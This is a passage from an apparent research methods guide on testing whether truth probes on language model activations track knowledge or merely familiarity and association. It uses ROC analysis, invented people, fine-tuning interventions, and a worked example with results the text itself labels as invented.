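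Truths that the documents state only a few times can provide the extra data for a probe. With K = 0.30 and g = 0.29, the probe should accept 0.30 + 0.20 = 50% of them, if the model knows them as well as the other truths. If it accepts 63% instead, that would suggest that knowledge leads the probe to accept truths with a probability of 0.50 but to reject falsehoods with a probability of only 0.21. These values also produce the original 85%, 55% and 20%, so we can't tell the two cases apart from those three figures alone.

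The third assumption is that knowledge and association operate independently. As in the memory experiments, this affects A but not K.

Lindsay and Jacoby's results suggest a further check. When most of the words in their Stroop task were mismatched, the estimate for word reading fell from 0.56 to 0.30, while the estimate for colour naming barely changed (0.84 and 0.88). Changing the strength of an association should similarly change A but not K.

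### Step 4: fit the ROC models

K depends on the threshold unless knowledge is all-or-none. The table compares two probes that, at one threshold, both accept 85% of true associated answers and 55% of false ones. In the first probe, knowledge either decides the verdict or contributes nothing. The second probe uses a single graded signal with equal variance for true and false answers.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate, all-or-none | K | Hit rate, graded | K |
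|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 0.30 | 8% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.30 | 36% | 0.26 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.30 | 65% | 0.35 |
| 55% | 85% | 0.30 | 85% | 0.30 |
| 70% | 100% | 0.30 | 92% | 0.22 |

Researchers should calculate K at several thresholds. If K changes as it does in the last column, they should report the AUROC on matched statements (0.74 for the graded probe) instead of a single value of K. They should also choose the thresholds using the prompt format they will test, because *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that its probes' scores were offset in a chat format the probes had not been trained on.

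Researchers can then fit the dual-process, unequal-variance and all-or-none models to the curve for one group of people and see which best predicts the curve for another. This comparison shows whether the signal that separates matched statements is graded. It can't show that the signal is knowledge, because that depends on how the statements were matched.

The models differ most at very low false-alarm rates, and these rates also matter in practice when a system screens many items. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) derives this for a system that searches N stored memories for a relevant one. To keep the expected number of false alarms constant as N grows, the false-alarm rate per item has to fall in proportion to 1/N, so performance depends on the far left of the ROC curve. The same applies to a probe that checks thousands of statements.

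If the true false-alarm rate is 0.1%, 200 lures produce 0.2 false alarms on average. There is an 82% chance of seeing none, and a single one would put the measured rate at 0.5%. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a common correction that adds half a false alarm to the count and one to the number of lures. With no false alarms, the corrected rate is 0.5/201, or 0.25%, so 200 lures can never produce an estimate of 0.1%.

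With 10,000 lures, we would expect ten false alarms. If we see exactly ten, a 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. In the earlier example where both models have an AUROC of 0.83, the dual-process model predicts a hit rate of 31 to 32% across that interval, and the unequal-variance model predicts 13 to 20%. 10,000 lures can therefore be enough to tell the two models apart.

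The researchers also need a threshold that strict. If they divided the scores equally among eight bins, the strictest threshold would be the top eighth, which is far too loose.

A set of 10,000 lures requires 5,000 invented people, with two associated falsehoods for each. This is feasible, since Wang and colleagues trained models on texts about 10,000 invented people. Real facts are much harder to find in such numbers. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) looked for facts that a model had probably memorised rather than inferred from cues, and found 601 for Llama 2 13B.

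The test should use people and facts that were not in the probe's training data. Brzezinka trained familiarity probes on questions in one language and tested them in another. When the test reused the training names, the probes for the Bielik models and two Gemma-4 models all kept at least 96% of their AUROC. On new names, the Bielik probes kept 98 to 100%, but the Gemma-4 probes kept only 74 to 93%.

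### Step 5: change familiarity and leave the fact in place

The first four steps compare different people or statements. An intervention can compare the same statements before and after familiarity changes. Researchers would take the fine-tuned model and train it further on several hundred new documents that describe half of the unfamiliar people without mentioning the tested facts. The other half would serve as controls. Researchers would keep the probe's weights fixed throughout.

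If the probe reads familiarity, its scores for both true and false statements about the first group should rise relative to the controls, which should not happen if it reads only knowledge. A second set of documents could link Tolvane to Lima in other ways, such as a holiday there. A probe that reads association should then give higher scores both to the true statement that Tolvane worked in Lima and to the false one that Tolvane was born there.

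Orhan found that further training can also damage recall, so the researchers should mix the original documents into this training for both groups and repeat the recall questions afterwards. If the model has forgotten where Tolvane was born, a lower score for the true statement is not evidence that the probe reads familiarity.

Steering requires fewer resources, but at the probe's own layer and token it cannot change how the probe ranks the statements, because it shifts all their scores by the same amount. The researchers would have to steer at an earlier layer, keep the change within the range that real names produce, and repeat the recall questions.

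For real facts, researchers could compare probe scores between models trained on different data, as Nik Khah did with loss (the average negative log-probability per token). Nik Khah ran the same 747 sentences through OLMo-2 and Pythia models, whose training data contained different numbers of copies of them. Using the same sentences cancels out most differences in style and difficulty, but the effect on probe scores might be too small to detect. For the pair of models with about 7 billion parameters, the difference in exposure correlated only weakly (−0.08) with the difference in loss. Exposure had a stronger effect above about a thousand copies, but those sentences were common in both sets of training data.

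### How the test could mislead

Label errors change K only slightly but can badly distort the left end of the ROC curve. If 5% of the associated falsehoods are really true, the probe accepts 56.5% of them instead of 55%, and K falls only from 0.30 to 0.285. But if just 1% of 10,000 lures are really true, then at a 30% hit rate about 30 of those 100 truths will count as false alarms, on top of the ten real ones, which raises the measured false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.4%. Using invented people largely avoids this problem because the researchers decide what is true, although the documents still need a check for contradictions.

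With real questions, automatic grading can introduce such errors. In Brzezinka's study, the language model that graded the answers marked about 88% of Gemma-4-12B's refusals as correct, so refusals should be a separate category.

If researchers train the probe on the crossed statements, the test measures whether the hidden states contain the information at all, so a good score does not show that an existing probe reads knowledge. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task itself, and therefore uses a probe trained on a model's first answers and kept fixed for the rest of the conversation. Researchers should likewise fix the existing probe's weights, layer and token before looking at the crossed statements.

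Correct guesses can also pass for knowledge. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts that earlier research treated as known to GPT-2 XL. They judged that the model probably relied on cues like this for 510 of them, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for it to have memorised. If such facts count as known, a probe that correctly detects a lack of knowledge will appear to fail. In the fine-tuned set, researchers can prevent this by assigning cities to names at random.

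Finally, the ROC models may fit equally well even with 10,000 lures. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* reports that its sensitivity estimates for Mistral changed by 0.45 on average with the choice of bins, so a slightly better fit for one ROC model should be treated as weak evidence.

*Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* discusses looking for a double dissociation instead of comparing fits. Here, that would require one change that affects K but not A, and another that affects A but not K. Linking people to cities in unrelated ways should raise A alone. Stating the facts equally often but in more varied wording might raise K alone. If both changes moved K and A together, a single graded signal would be the simpler explanation. That result would not settle how many processes there are, but the AUROC on equally associated answers does not depend on which memory model is right.

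### A worked verdict on invented results

Suppose researchers run the test on an existing probe, with 5,000 invented people. All the results in this example are invented.

| AUROC | Familiar people | Unfamiliar people |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, unassociated falsehoods | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Probe, equally associated falsehoods | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Log-probability alone, equally associated falsehoods | 0.51 | 0.50 |
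| Number of mentions alone, equally associated falsehoods | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The probe's AUROC is 0.66 for separating truths about unfamiliar people from associated falsehoods about familiar ones, and 0.80 when the truths are about familiar people and the associated falsehoods are about unfamiliar ones. At the chosen threshold, the probe accepts 85% of associated truths, 55% of associated falsehoods and 20% of unassociated falsehoods. It also accepts 52% of truths stated only a few times in the documents, close to the predicted 50%. But K varies from 0.07 at a false-alarm rate of 1% to 0.35 at 30%.

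Training the model further on documents about certain people that omit the tested facts raises all the probe's scores for statements about those people by 0.3 standard deviations relative to the controls. The probe's AUROC for telling true statements about them from equally associated falsehoods stays at 0.73, and the model still recalls the facts.

The values of 0.74 and 0.73 refute the hypotheses that the probe reads only familiarity, only association or only fluency. Its scores also rise with association and familiarity, so it does not read only knowledge either. Because K varies with the threshold as it would for a graded signal, the researchers should not report that the probe uses knowledge for 30% of statements.

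Researchers can instead compare the signals in standard deviations of the probe's score. The z-scores for the acceptance rates of associated truths (85%) and associated falsehoods (55%) differ by 0.9, which is the effect of knowledge when association is equal. Those for associated falsehoods (55%) and unassociated falsehoods (20%) differ by 1.0, which is the effect of association among falsehoods. Familiarity adds 0.3. The probe therefore reads knowledge and association about equally, and familiarity less. It would be a poor safeguard against errors like the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, because it accepts 55% of associated falsehoods at this threshold.

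If the AUROC on equally associated falsehoods had been 0.51 instead, the 0.91 on unassociated ones would have reflected association alone. If the model's own judgement then separated the same statements well, the probe would have missed a difference that the model could detect.
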